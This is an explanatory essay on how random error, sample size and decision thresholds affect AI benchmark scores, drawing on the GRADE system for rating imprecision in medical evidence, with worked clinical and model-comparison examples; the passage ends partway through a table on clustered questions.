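# Imprecision in AI evaluation results: sample sizes, error bars and decision thresholds

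## What a benchmark score estimates and how GRADE rates evidence

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmark scores to compare models, and some developers use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. Because a benchmark score is measured on a limited sample, it contains random error, sometimes too much to support the conclusion people draw from it. Clinical trials have the same problem. Medical guideline writers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain a body of evidence is. One reason to lower a GRADE rating is imprecision, which means uncertainty from random error.

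### Sixty questions out of a hundred

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. As a record of that test, 60% is exact and needs no error bar. But people usually read it as an estimate of either the model's average score if it took the same 100 questions many times, or its average score over all questions of that kind, most of which nobody has written. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when their generalized accuracies are statistically indistinguishable.

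*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) targets the wider quantity and treats the items as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. Anthropic's summary of that paper for general readers, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this population a "question universe" and describes the aim as measuring skill separately from the luck of which questions were drawn. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also favors the wider target and finds few uses for the narrower one, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of famous open problems that are worth solving for their own sake. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the narrower target a larger role, for instance when the question is which of two models does better on one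 published benchmark.

The wider reading treats benchmark items as a random sample from a larger population, but hardly anybody draws them at random. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 LeetCode programming problems, chosen because they were the newest. They concede that treating these problems as a sample from a larger population is an idealisation. Still, a claim such as "this model can write working code" is about more than 99 exercises, so the larger population seems the right target for most claims that matter. The interval for that target accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but not for a set of items that was unrepresentative from the start.

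### Two sources of random error

The first source is the choice of items. Wang gives an example in which it is the only source. Two models take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If A can correctly answer half of all such questions, its score on a fresh set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a different draw of questions could easily produce a gap of two. The result therefore doesn't show that B is better, even though repeating the same test would give 50 and 52 every time.

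The second source is randomness in the model's answers. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same model can pass an item in one run (one complete pass over the items) and fail it in the next. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) is a set of 200 multiple-choice questions for models that operate scientific simulation software. In four runs with the same set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 42 items right every time and 40 wrong every time. The other 118, or 59%, were right in some runs and wrong in others.

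With a single answer to each question, one short formula covers both sources together. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value that chance alone produces, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the model with 60 correct answers that is 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, from 50.4% to 69.6%. Because n stands under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many items. (The formula assumes independent items and a reasonably large number of them; it becomes unreliable for tests with only tens of items.)

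Asking each question several times brings in a second formula, since repetition reduces one kind of error and leaves the other alone. Give every item i its own probability of success, x_i. The item variance is the variance of x_i from one item to another. The run variance is the average of x_i(1 − x_i), the scatter of single answers around an item's own probability. If the model answers each of n items K times, and the score is the average over everything, then

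Var(estimate) = (item variance + run variance / K) / n.

Raising n shrinks both terms, but raising K shrinks only the second, so once run variance / K is small beside the item variance, further runs barely reduce the total. Miller considers a case where the items' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The item variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6, so a second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

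Zhou and colleagues measured the two parts on real models and found much less to gain from repetition. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, and on average about 80% of the problems came out the same way on all five attempts. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for roughly 74% of the variance of a single answer, so unlimited repetition would have narrowed its confidence interval by only 14%. By contrast, 59% of the items on *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* were unstable, so such figures may not carry over from one benchmark to another. Zhou and colleagues ran most models at a setting that makes answers less random than is common in repeated-run work, and their problems tended to be either easy or hopeless for a given model.

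If the model with a score of 60% had variance split in the same 74-to-26 proportion, its 95% intervals would have the following half-widths, in percentage points:

| Answers per question | For new questions of the kind | For these 100 questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 8.3 | 0 |

The right-hand column leaves out the item variance because a repeat of the test would use the same items. In the extreme case Ye describes, a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. It scores exactly 50% on every run, so its score on that fixed set has no random error, even though the usual formula for a proportion gives a nonzero standard error.

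Pooling five answers to each of 100 questions as if they were 500 independent results gives a half-width of 4.3 points, which is half the correct width for new questions and twice the correct width for the fixed set. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for the existing ones by a median factor of 1.96. A single run is enough to estimate the interval for new questions, but not for the fixed set, because it cannot separate item variance from run variance.

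Analysts can use bootstrapping instead of a formula. A computer draws 100 items with replacement from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It scores the new set, then repeats the process thousands of times to show how much the score varies. Miller thinks this is unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. Zhou and colleagues used a two-level version that redraws the problems and then the runs within each problem.

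### What a confidence interval means

The 95% in the 95% confidence interval of 50.4% to 69.6% describes the method used to compute it. If testers repeatedly drew sets of 100 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true ability, provided that all the assumptions behind the calculation held. Any one interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that it is a fallacy to say the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 50.4% and 69.6%. Giving a probability for the true value requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible each value was before the test. The result is a Bayesian credible interval.

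About 83% of repeat tests will land in the first test's 95% interval, according to work by Cumming and colleagues that *On variation and uncertainty* cites. The share is lower than 95% because the repeat score has random error too. So if another team wrote 100 new questions of the same kind and gave them to the same model, a score below 50% or above 70% would not be very surprising, and would not suggest that either team had made a mistake.

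### Errors that more items do not cure

A larger test reduces random error, which is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but does not reduce bias, which shifts the score in one direction. Suppose a model's true ability is 50%, but its training data contained enough of the test questions to lift its score to 60%. With 100 questions, the interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6% and just excludes the true value. With 10,000 questions, leaked at the same rate, it runs from about 59% to 61%, which is a more precise estimate of the inflated score. The remedy for leaks is to keep the test questions secret. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme to test models on data that developers cannot see, to prevent leaks from inflating scores, according to PYMNTS's trade-press report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. Bias can also lower a score. A badly worded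 prompt may hold a model below what it can do on every item, and testing it on 10,000 items will not correct the shortfall.

Attempts to remove random error can introduce bias. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest option, which eliminates the run variance, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for that purpose. Suppose a model's chance of a correct answer on a true-or-false test is spread evenly over items between one third and one, so that its average score is 67%. At temperature zero it gets every item with a chance above one half right and every other item wrong, and its score rises to 75%. That score is correct for the model at temperature zero, but eight points too high for anyone who deploys it at its ordinary setting. The item variance also grows about fivefold.

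### How GRADE expresses certainty

GRADE keeps random error apart from these other faults. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, list five reasons for rating down, that is, for lowering the level:

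- risk of bias, from flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- inconsistency, when studies disagree without a good explanation
- indirectness, when the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in question
- imprecision
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results never appear

In an AI evaluation, leaked questions would count as risk of bias, and exercises that look little like real work would count as indirectness. A narrow confidence interval resolves neither problem. According to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's national health research council (NHMRC), each concern can lower the rating by one or two levels, but never below "very low".

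The GRADE Working Group took some time to settle what its levels of certainty measure. Under the traditional wording, reproduced in *Progestogens for maintenance tocolysis in symptomatic women*, a review of a hormone treatment for preterm labour, high certainty means being very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and very low certainty means that the true effect is probably far from it. This wording leaves "close" undefined. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with what is now the official definition, that certainty is confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range. The threshold is the value at which the conclusion or the decision would change. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a simplified version of the system, keeps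 this definition and uses the width of the 95% confidence interval as the main sign of random error.

Hultcrantz and colleagues illustrate the point with an imaginary drug that prevents strokes in 1.3% of patients, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 2.0%. If the drug is cheap and harmless, doctors might recommend it for any benefit above 0.5%. The whole interval lies above that threshold, so certainty stays high. If the drug also causes heart attacks, doctors might demand a benefit of at least 1%. The interval includes values below 1%, so certainty drops to moderate, although the data are the same.

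Reviewers also apply this definition where there is no drug or comparison, as when they estimate prevalence, the share of a population with some condition. A benchmark score is the same kind of share. For the claim that the model with 60 correct answers can handle more than half of all such questions, the interval lies above the threshold by less than half a point, but it would include a threshold of 55%. If the claim concerns only these 100 questions, and the model's answers vary from run to run as little as in the data of Zhou and colleagues, the interval shrinks to between 55.1% and 64.9% and lies above both thresholds.

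## How GRADE decides whether evidence is too imprecise

Because a GRADE rating depends on the threshold, reviewers choose the threshold and the claim before they judge the width of the interval. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt and colleagues describe the procedure for the simplest case, a comparison of one treatment with one alternative.

### From a threshold to a claim

The reviewer first chooses between two thresholds. If the question is whether the treatment has any effect, the suitable threshold is the null, a difference of zero. If the question is whether the effect is big enough to matter, it is the minimal important difference (MID), the smallest change in an outcome that patients perceive as important.

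Next, the reviewer pools the studies' results into one best estimate (the point estimate) and states it as an absolute difference, such as deaths avoided per 1,000 patients. A relative difference doesn't show how much patients benefit, because halving a risk could mean lowering it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%.

The point estimate then determines which claim the reviewer rates. If the estimate exceeds the MID, the reviewer rates the certainty that the treatment has an important effect. If it falls short of the MID, the reviewer rates the certainty that the treatment has little or no effect. A reviewer who chose the null as the threshold rates the certainty of a benefit or a harm, depending on which side of zero the estimate falls. But if the estimate is very close to zero, the natural reading is "little or no difference", and the reviewer needs an MID to define "little".

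A wide interval also weakens a claim of "no important difference." Two AI models with equal scores on a small benchmark may still differ a lot in true performance.

### One level or two

If the interval crosses the threshold, the reviewer rates down by at least one level. Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with trials of corticosteroids, a type of anti-inflammatory drug, in patients who caught pneumonia outside hospital. The drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. With the null as the threshold, certainty stays high because the whole interval shows a benefit. It also stays high with an MID of 5 deaths per 1,000, because even the smallest reduction in the interval, 6 deaths, is larger than that. With an MID of 10, the interval includes reductions too small to matter, so certainty drops to moderate.

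The reviewer considers lowering certainty by a second level when the interval crosses more than one threshold, especially when it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. For example, in patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a reduced dose of corticosteroids led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than the standard dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. With a minimal important difference (MID) of 10 deaths per 1,000, that interval includes both an important reduction and an important increase in deaths, so certainty falls two levels, from high to low.

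Checking the wording leads to the same result. GRADE pairs each level of certainty with a standard phrase: a treatment "has" a benefit (high), "likely has" one (moderate) or "may have" one (low), and at very low certainty reviewers say they are very uncertain. Guyatt and colleagues think "likely reduces deaths" would be too strong for a result compatible with 36 extra deaths per 1,000, so they prefer "may". This check works backwards from the wording to the rating, and it is partly a matter of taste.

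In *GRADE Guidance 34*, Zeng, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2022) worked through more cases of the same kind. The table shows three of them alongside the two above, with all figures per 1,000 patients.

| Treatment and outcome | Estimate (95% interval) | MID | Claim | Levels down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corticosteroids for pneumonia, deaths | 29 fewer (52 fewer to 6 fewer) | 5 | Important reduction | 0 |
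| The same | The same | 10 | Important reduction | 1 |
| Corticosteroids for sepsis, deaths | 22 fewer (41 fewer to 0 fewer) | 5 | Important reduction | 1 |
| Corticosteroids for sepsis, deaths within about a month | 18 fewer (41 fewer to 8 more) | 5 | Important reduction | 2 |
| Reduced-dose corticosteroids for vasculitis, deaths | 21 fewer (60 fewer to 36 more) | 10 | Important reduction | 2 |
| Thyroid hormone for a mildly underactive thyroid, cardiovascular events | 6 fewer (28 fewer to 36 more) | 15 | Little or no effect | 2 |

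The two results for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have similar estimates. In the first, the interval stops at zero, so a doctor who trusts the result risks giving a drug that doesn't work, but probably not one that kills. In the second, the interval reaches 8 extra deaths, above the MID of 5, so the certainty rating for that result drops a second level. The thyroid data are compatible with both an important benefit and an important harm, even though the result looks like a finding of no difference.

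### Fragile results

An interval can lie well clear of the threshold and still deserve little trust. *GRADE guidelines 6. Rating the quality of evidence* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of bisoprolol, a beta blocker (a drug that slows the heart), in 112 patients having blood vessel surgery. Two of the 59 patients who took bisoprolol died or had a heart attack, compared with 18 of the 53 who did not take it. The relative risk (the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it) was about 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.41. Taken at face value, this interval means that the drug prevents at least 59% of these events, and no plausible threshold would fall inside it.

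These results are based on 20 events. If five of them had occurred in the bisoprolol group instead of the other group, the counts would have been 7 of 59 with bisoprolol and 13 of 53 without it. The relative risk would then have been 0.48, which is outside the original interval. The new interval would have been about 0.21 to 1.12, which includes a relative risk of 1, or no effect.

The investigators stopped the trial early because the effect looked so large, and trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it. Also, among thousands of small early trials, some will show a large effect by luck, and those attract the attention. Finally, the usual confidence interval assumes that all patients start with the same risk, but some are much sicker than others, and random assignment evens out the two groups only when the groups are large.

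Larger trials of beta blockers in surgery did not confirm the promising early results. The 2011 paper also discusses a meta-analysis with over 10,000 patients and 295 deaths, in which the relative risk of death with beta blockers was 1.24, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.56. The outcome and the mix of patients differed from those in the bisoprolol trial, but the estimate points towards harm.

The bisoprolol trial's lead author, Don Poldermans, left Erasmus University in Rotterdam in 2011 after accusations of scientific misconduct. Retraction Watch's *“Wide differences in the memories” prompt expression of concern for Poldermans paper* (2014) reports that a university committee examined the trial and found that most of the written documentation was missing. People who had worked on the trial had different memories of how they had determined the outcomes. The publication had suggested that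 a safety committee decided to stop the trial, but three members of the steering committee's executive board made the decision. The university committee could neither confirm nor dispel doubts about the results. Poldermans has admitted failing to obtain informed consent from some patients in one phase of the research, but denies fabricating data.

GRADE would treat those problems as risk of bias, and no sample size calculation could have revealed them. But in 2011, the number of events was already enough reason for caution, even for a reader who knew nothing about how the trial was conducted.

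### The optimal information size

GRADE also checks the amount of data to catch fragile results. The optimal information size (OIS) is the number of patients that a single, adequately powered trial would need. If the studies together contain fewer patients than that, the reviewer rates down the evidence even if the confidence interval does not cross the threshold.

The calculation for a yes-or-no outcome has four inputs:

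- α, the accepted chance of finding an effect when there is none, usually 0.05
- β, the accepted chance of missing a real effect, usually 0.20, which gives a power of 80%
- the share of untreated patients who have the event
- a modest relative reduction in risk, usually 20% or 25%

If p₁ is the risk without treatment and p₂ the risk with it, a standard formula for the total number of patients in two equal groups is

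N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual α and β.

In the 2011 paper, Guyatt and colleagues apply the check to antibiotics for patients with neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight studies compared preventive antibiotics with no such treatment, and only one was statistically significant by itself. Pooled, they gave a relative risk of 0.38 for death from infection, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.69. This apparently robust effect came from only 69 deaths among 1,022 patients. The risk without antibiotics was 6.9%, and a 25% reduction would bring it to about 5.2%. To detect that reduction, the formula requires roughly 6,000 patients, about six times as many as the studies had. Guyatt and colleagues report 6,400, presumably because their calculator used a slightly different version of the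 formula. (They print β as 0.02, which must be a slip for 0.2, since 0.02 would require about 12,000 patients.)

The result here depends mostly on the choice of a modest reduction. With the observed reduction of 62%, the formula would require fewer than 800 patients and the evidence would pass easily. But the observed reduction is the number in doubt, so using it to decide whether there are enough data would be circular.

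The number of events matters most in calculating the optimal information size (OIS). If untreated patients have a 20% risk of the event and treatment reduces that risk by 25%, the OIS is about 2,000 patients or, equivalently, 325 events. GRADE makes an exception for very large samples in which events are rare.

Reviewers run this check only when the interval clears the threshold and the effect is suspiciously large. Guyatt and colleagues put that point in the 2025 paper at a relative reduction of more than 40%, or possibly 30%, because randomized trials seldom find effects of that size and attempts to replicate them often fail. For moderate effects, an interval that clears the threshold is enough. The flow chart in the same paper gives these cut-offs:

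| Type of outcome | Amount of data | Levels down |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Upper end of the interval at least 3 times the lower end (relative risk), or at least 2.5 times (odds ratio) | Consider 2 |
| Yes or no | Ratio below those values, sample smaller than the OIS | 1 |
| Yes or no | Ratio below those values, sample at least as large as the OIS | 0 |
| Measured on a scale | Sample smaller than 30% of the OIS | Consider 2 |
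| Measured on a scale | Sample smaller than the OIS | 1 |
| Measured on a scale | Sample at least as large as the OIS, or at least 800 patients | 0 |

The ratios save the reviewer a calculation. Zeng and colleagues explain that the ratios come from simulations in which an interval that wide always meant a sample far below the OIS, for every reasonable baseline risk and effect the researchers chose. A rough calculation also shows a large shortfall when events are uncommon and split evenly between the two groups. An upper end 3 times the lower end then corresponds to about 50 events in total, whereas the OIS typically requires about 300.

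Under these cut-offs, the neutropenia result could be rated down two levels, because the upper end of its confidence interval (0.69) is 3.3 times the lower end (0.21). The 2011 paper said only that rating down might be warranted. In the bisoprolol trial, the upper end is more than 16 times the lower end.

### How the rule changed

*Arriving at a bottom line for evidence quality* proposed an early, cruder version of these rules. A result counted as precise if its interval excluded a null effect and the studies either met the OIS or contained more than 300 events. If the interval included a null effect, reviewers would rate down when it also allowed a relative change in risk of more than 25% in either direction. Guyatt, Kunz and Oxman, who wrote the proposal, conceded that any such criteria involve "some degree of arbitrariness" but saw no other way to make reviewers consistent.

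The 2011 paper split the rule into one for clinical guidelines and one for systematic reviews. Guideline writers, who recommend treatments, were to compare the confidence interval with the threshold at which their recommendation would change. Reviewers, who only summarize evidence, were to start from the OIS, on the grounds that weighing benefits against harms was not their job.

The two rules could lead to different ratings of the same data. A trial with 19,185 patients compared clopidogrel with aspirin, both of which prevent blood clots. Strokes, heart attacks and similar events affected 5.32% of patients on clopidogrel and 5.83% of those on aspirin, a relative risk of 0.91 with an interval from 0.83 to 0.99. For a guideline, the paper rated this evidence down one level because the true reduction could be only 1%, too small to justify recommending what was then an expensive drug. Under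 the other rule, a reviewer would not have rated it down, because nearly 2,000 events easily meet the OIS and the interval excludes a relative risk of 1.

Guidance 34 ended the split in 2022, and reviews and guidelines now both start from the threshold and the interval. Zeng and colleagues had concluded from a decade of use that reviews help readers most when they relate results to a threshold. The paper also encouraged reviewers to be readier to lower certainty by two levels, and allowed them to lower it by three when the two ends of an interval suggest very different conclusions. The vasculitis result would drop three levels, from high to very low, if reviewers regarded both 60 fewer and 36 more deaths per 1,000 as large effects.

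*GRADE guidance 35*, a companion paper by Schünemann, Neumann and colleagues (2022), labelled imprecision serious, very serious or extremely serious when it lowers the rating by one, two or three levels respectively. It also added thresholds between small, moderate and large effects, and renamed the OIS the "review information size".

*Core GRADE 2* drops some of this. It reports that users struggled with the extra thresholds and gained little from them, and its flow chart stops at two levels. Core GRADE is an independent proposal that the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed, but the group has simplified its own guidance too. It used to sort thresholds by how much context went into choosing them, which confused people. *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, by Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, withdrew those categories in 2025, and the group now refers only to chosen thresholds or ranges.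 That year the group also launched the GRADE Book as its official source. Cochrane says the book contains major changes based on decision thresholds. Reviewers therefore no longer have reason to differ over where to start, though they may still differ over whether a third level is available.

### Value judgments and borderline cases

Critics of the rule can point to the pneumonia example, where certainty is high or moderate depending on whether someone thinks that saving 6 lives per 1,000 patients is important. That value judgment determines a rating that many readers will take for a statistical finding.

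The OIS has the same problem. For outcomes measured on a scale, it depends mainly on the smallest difference worth detecting and the standard deviation. In the 2011 paper's example, corticosteroids shortened hospital stays by 1.42 days across studies totaling 602 patients with chronic lung disease. If the smallest difference that matters is one day, the OIS is 364, 636 or 754 patients, depending on which study supplies the standard deviation. A threshold of half a day would quadruple those numbers, making 602 patients far too few, while 602 would be more than enough for a threshold of a day and a half.

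GRADE's developers accept all this, but reply that the system makes judgments explicit and doesn't guarantee that reasonable people will agree. Zeng and colleagues add that useful reviews always involve some value judgments, which reviewers should label as such. They also note that it is often easier to say whether one end of an interval would matter to patients than to name an exact threshold. Ideally the values would be those of patients or the public, though there is little evidence of what those values are.

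I think the reply is right but incomplete. Choosing the null still involves a judgment, because it treats any difference above zero as worth having. But stating the threshold explicitly does little to prevent bias if reviewers choose it after seeing the interval. Anyone who wanted a high rating for the pneumonia trials could have chosen an MID of 5. Reviewers need to choose the threshold before they see the interval, or at least justify it on grounds that don't depend on the result.

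Another complaint is that imprecision comes in degrees but the rule cuts it into steps. The 95% level is also a convention. A 90% interval for the pneumonia trials would run from about 48 to 10 fewer deaths and would barely touch the MID of 10. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that the underlying quantities are "actually continua" and advised reviewers to record close calls. They would take off one level in total for evidence with borderline problems in both imprecision and risk of bias. This makes the steps less abrupt, but it also makes the final rating harder for someone else to reproduce.

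### Do reviewers apply the rule consistently?

The best evidence on this comes from *Assessing imprecision in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Castellini, Bruschettini and colleagues, 2018), which took the 100 most recent eligible Cochrane reviews as of February 2017 and picked one yes-or-no outcome from each. It compared three ratings of imprecision, including the review's own rating and one that Castellini and colleagues made by applying the GRADE handbook. For theirs, they used the usual α and β and assumed a 25% reduction in risk where the review named no effect of interest.

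The remaining rating came from Trial Sequential Analysis, a statistical method that treats a meta-analysis like a single trial whose investigators check the data repeatedly. It adds studies in order of publication and requires much stronger evidence when there is little data. It also increases the required sample size when the studies' results differ. If the accumulated result did not cross a boundary for benefit, harm or futility, the team counted the outcome as imprecise.

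The review authors rated down 48 of the 100 outcomes, compared with 64 under the handbook and 69 under Trial Sequential Analysis. Castellini and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.43 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.58) between the review authors' ratings and those based on the handbook, which differed on 30 outcomes. It was 0.66 (0.49 to 0.79) between the handbook and Trial Sequential Analysis.

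In most of the disagreements, reviewers were more lenient than Trial Sequential Analysis. It found 25 of the 52 outcomes they had not rated down to be imprecise, but found only 4 of the 48 they had rated down to be precise enough. Only 13 reviews stated any criteria for judging imprecision, and only 2 gave enough detail for others to repeat the judgment. Reviewers who wrote down no threshold and no OIS were more lenient than the rule they cited, which looks to me like a failure to use the rule rather than a flaw in it.

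The higher kappa warrants some caution. The same team produced both sets of ratings and used the same α, β and reduction in risk for each, so the ratings were bound to agree to some extent. The choice of reduction also affected the results. Trial Sequential Analysis marked down 60 outcomes when the reduction was 30% instead of 25%, and 73 when it was 20%. The handbook of the time also followed the 2011 rule for reviews, which starts with the OIS, so these data cannot show whether raters agree more under the version that starts from a threshold.

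### GRADE ratings of AI systems so far

Medical reviewers have begun to use GRADE on studies of AI, and imprecision is a regular reason for rating the evidence down. Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, reviewed seven studies of language models that write or simplify letters to hospital outpatients. The largest study had 70 letters and the smallest 4 scripted consultations. The reviewers judged imprecision "serious" for every outcome because the studies were few and small. They did not name a threshold, interval or OIS.

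Their imprecision ratings also made no difference to the final certainty ratings. They classed all seven studies as observational, and GRADE starts observational evidence at low certainty. One serious concern lowers it to very low, the bottom of the scale, and every outcome had at least two serious concerns besides imprecision.

Three other reviews also cite imprecision. *Application, performance and limitations of artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prediction*, which covers pain in the face and mouth, counts small samples and poorly reported confidence intervals as imprecision but still rates the certainty of most outcomes as moderate. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* lists imprecise estimates among the reasons for generally low certainty. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*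 gives reasons for imprecision that include small datasets, few evaluators and the lack of standardized thresholds.

*Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots* provides the numbers needed for a proper rating. It pooled studies of how often chatbots agree with clinicians about a patient's risk from surgery, and the estimate was 90%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 99%. Suppose a hospital would use such a chatbot only if it agreed with clinicians at least 80% of the time. The estimate is above that threshold, so the claim to be rated is that the chatbot is good enough. The interval crosses the threshold, which lowers the rating by one level. A second level seems justified because the interval extends far enough below the threshold to include chatbots that disagree with clinicians more often than they agree. The data support little more than the claim that the chatbot may be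 good enough.

No published assessment appears to have taken an evaluation of an AI model through the full sequence of claim, threshold, interval and information size. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) is the closest attempt outside medicine. It reviews methods that send each query to a suitable model or part of a model, and it adapts GRADE's five reasons for rating down certainty to claims about benchmark results. Claims that one family of methods outperforms another started at low certainty, because the studies were observational and chose their own baselines, and all of them ended at low or very low. The review compared the families by vote counting, which tallies how many studies favor each side. This gives no pooled estimate of the difference, and so no interval to compare with a threshold.

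## Comparing two models on a question benchmark

People mostly use benchmark scores to compare models. A company may be choosing which of two models to buy, or a developer may be checking whether a new version beats the old one. To use GRADE to rate a claim that one model beats another, a reviewer needs the difference between their scores and a confidence interval for that difference. Miller explains how to calculate both, using invented scores for two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks.

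| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematical reasoning | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 |

(One table in the paper gives Dreadnought's HumanEval score as 87.7%, but only 86.7% fits the difference.)

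Miller's analysis favors Galleon, because its lead on MATH is the only difference in this table that chance doesn't easily explain. Most readers would probably pick Dreadnought, which leads on the other two benchmarks by slightly larger margins, though its lead on HumanEval amounts to five questions.

### Comparing question by question

The simplest method treats the two scores as unrelated and combines their standard errors:

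SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

On MATH, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 1.0 point and a 95% interval from +0.6 to +4.4. This calculation would be correct if the models had answered different sets of questions.

In fact both models answered the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard ones, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes much less. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by subtracting the scores question by question. A question counts +1 if only Galleon got it right, −1 if only Dreadnought did, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √n. The same result follows from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the models' scores on individual questions:

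SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

| Benchmark | Correlation | Unpaired 95% interval | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.50 | +0.6 to +4.4 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 0.64 | −11.7 to +5.5 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 0.37 | −7.0 to +1.6 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

The paired intervals are Miller's, and the unpaired ones follow from the standard errors in the paper. (For HumanEval, the printed standard errors and correlation imply a wider paired interval than the printed one, about −8.3 to +2.1. The ratings below would be the same with either.)

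If the two models' standard errors are equal, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by the fraction r, the correlation between their scores on each question. Anthropic puts this correlation at 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. In that range, pairing reduces the variance as much as having 1.4 to 3.3 times as many questions would, and it requires only keeping the results for each question.

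Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which model is better. The HumanEval scores and correlation imply that about 15 of the 164 questions are of this kind, with Dreadnought right on ten and Galleon on five. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a fair coin toss, and 15 tosses give a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time.

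The share of disagreements also helps with planning. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compares ways of prompting a model, partly on 527 school mathematics problems. In a pilot, two set-ups gave different answers to 32.5% of the problems, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy could be at most √(0.325/527), or 2.5 percentage points. According to the study's plan, there was only a 52% chance of showing that one set-up was not worse than the other by more than a chosen margin, even if the two were exactly equal. A correction for multiple comparisons lowered that chance to 19%.

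Wang measured paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models of similar ability is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The formula gives the same result for a correlation of 0.5. For a model that scores 50% on HumanEval, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, but only 8 in a paired one.

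Wang also found that randomness in the answers usually adds more uncertainty to the paired difference than the choice of questions does, so averaging repeated answers can narrow the interval much further. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse for a single model's score. Both findings can hold because pairing removes the variation from question difficulty that the models share, but not the randomness in their answers.

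### Questions that come in groups

The calculation so far assumes that every question is an independent draw. MGSM breaks this assumption because it contains 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in German will probably fail it in French too, so the ten versions provide less information than ten different problems. The same is true of reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Statisticians call a group of related questions like these a cluster.

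A clustered standard error adds a term for questions whose results tend to agree:

SE_clustered² = SE_naive² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions in the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, counted in both orders. If a model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If all questions in a cluster always get the same score, each cluster counts as a single question.

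Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic models. The last column of the table shows how many independent questions would be equally informative, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
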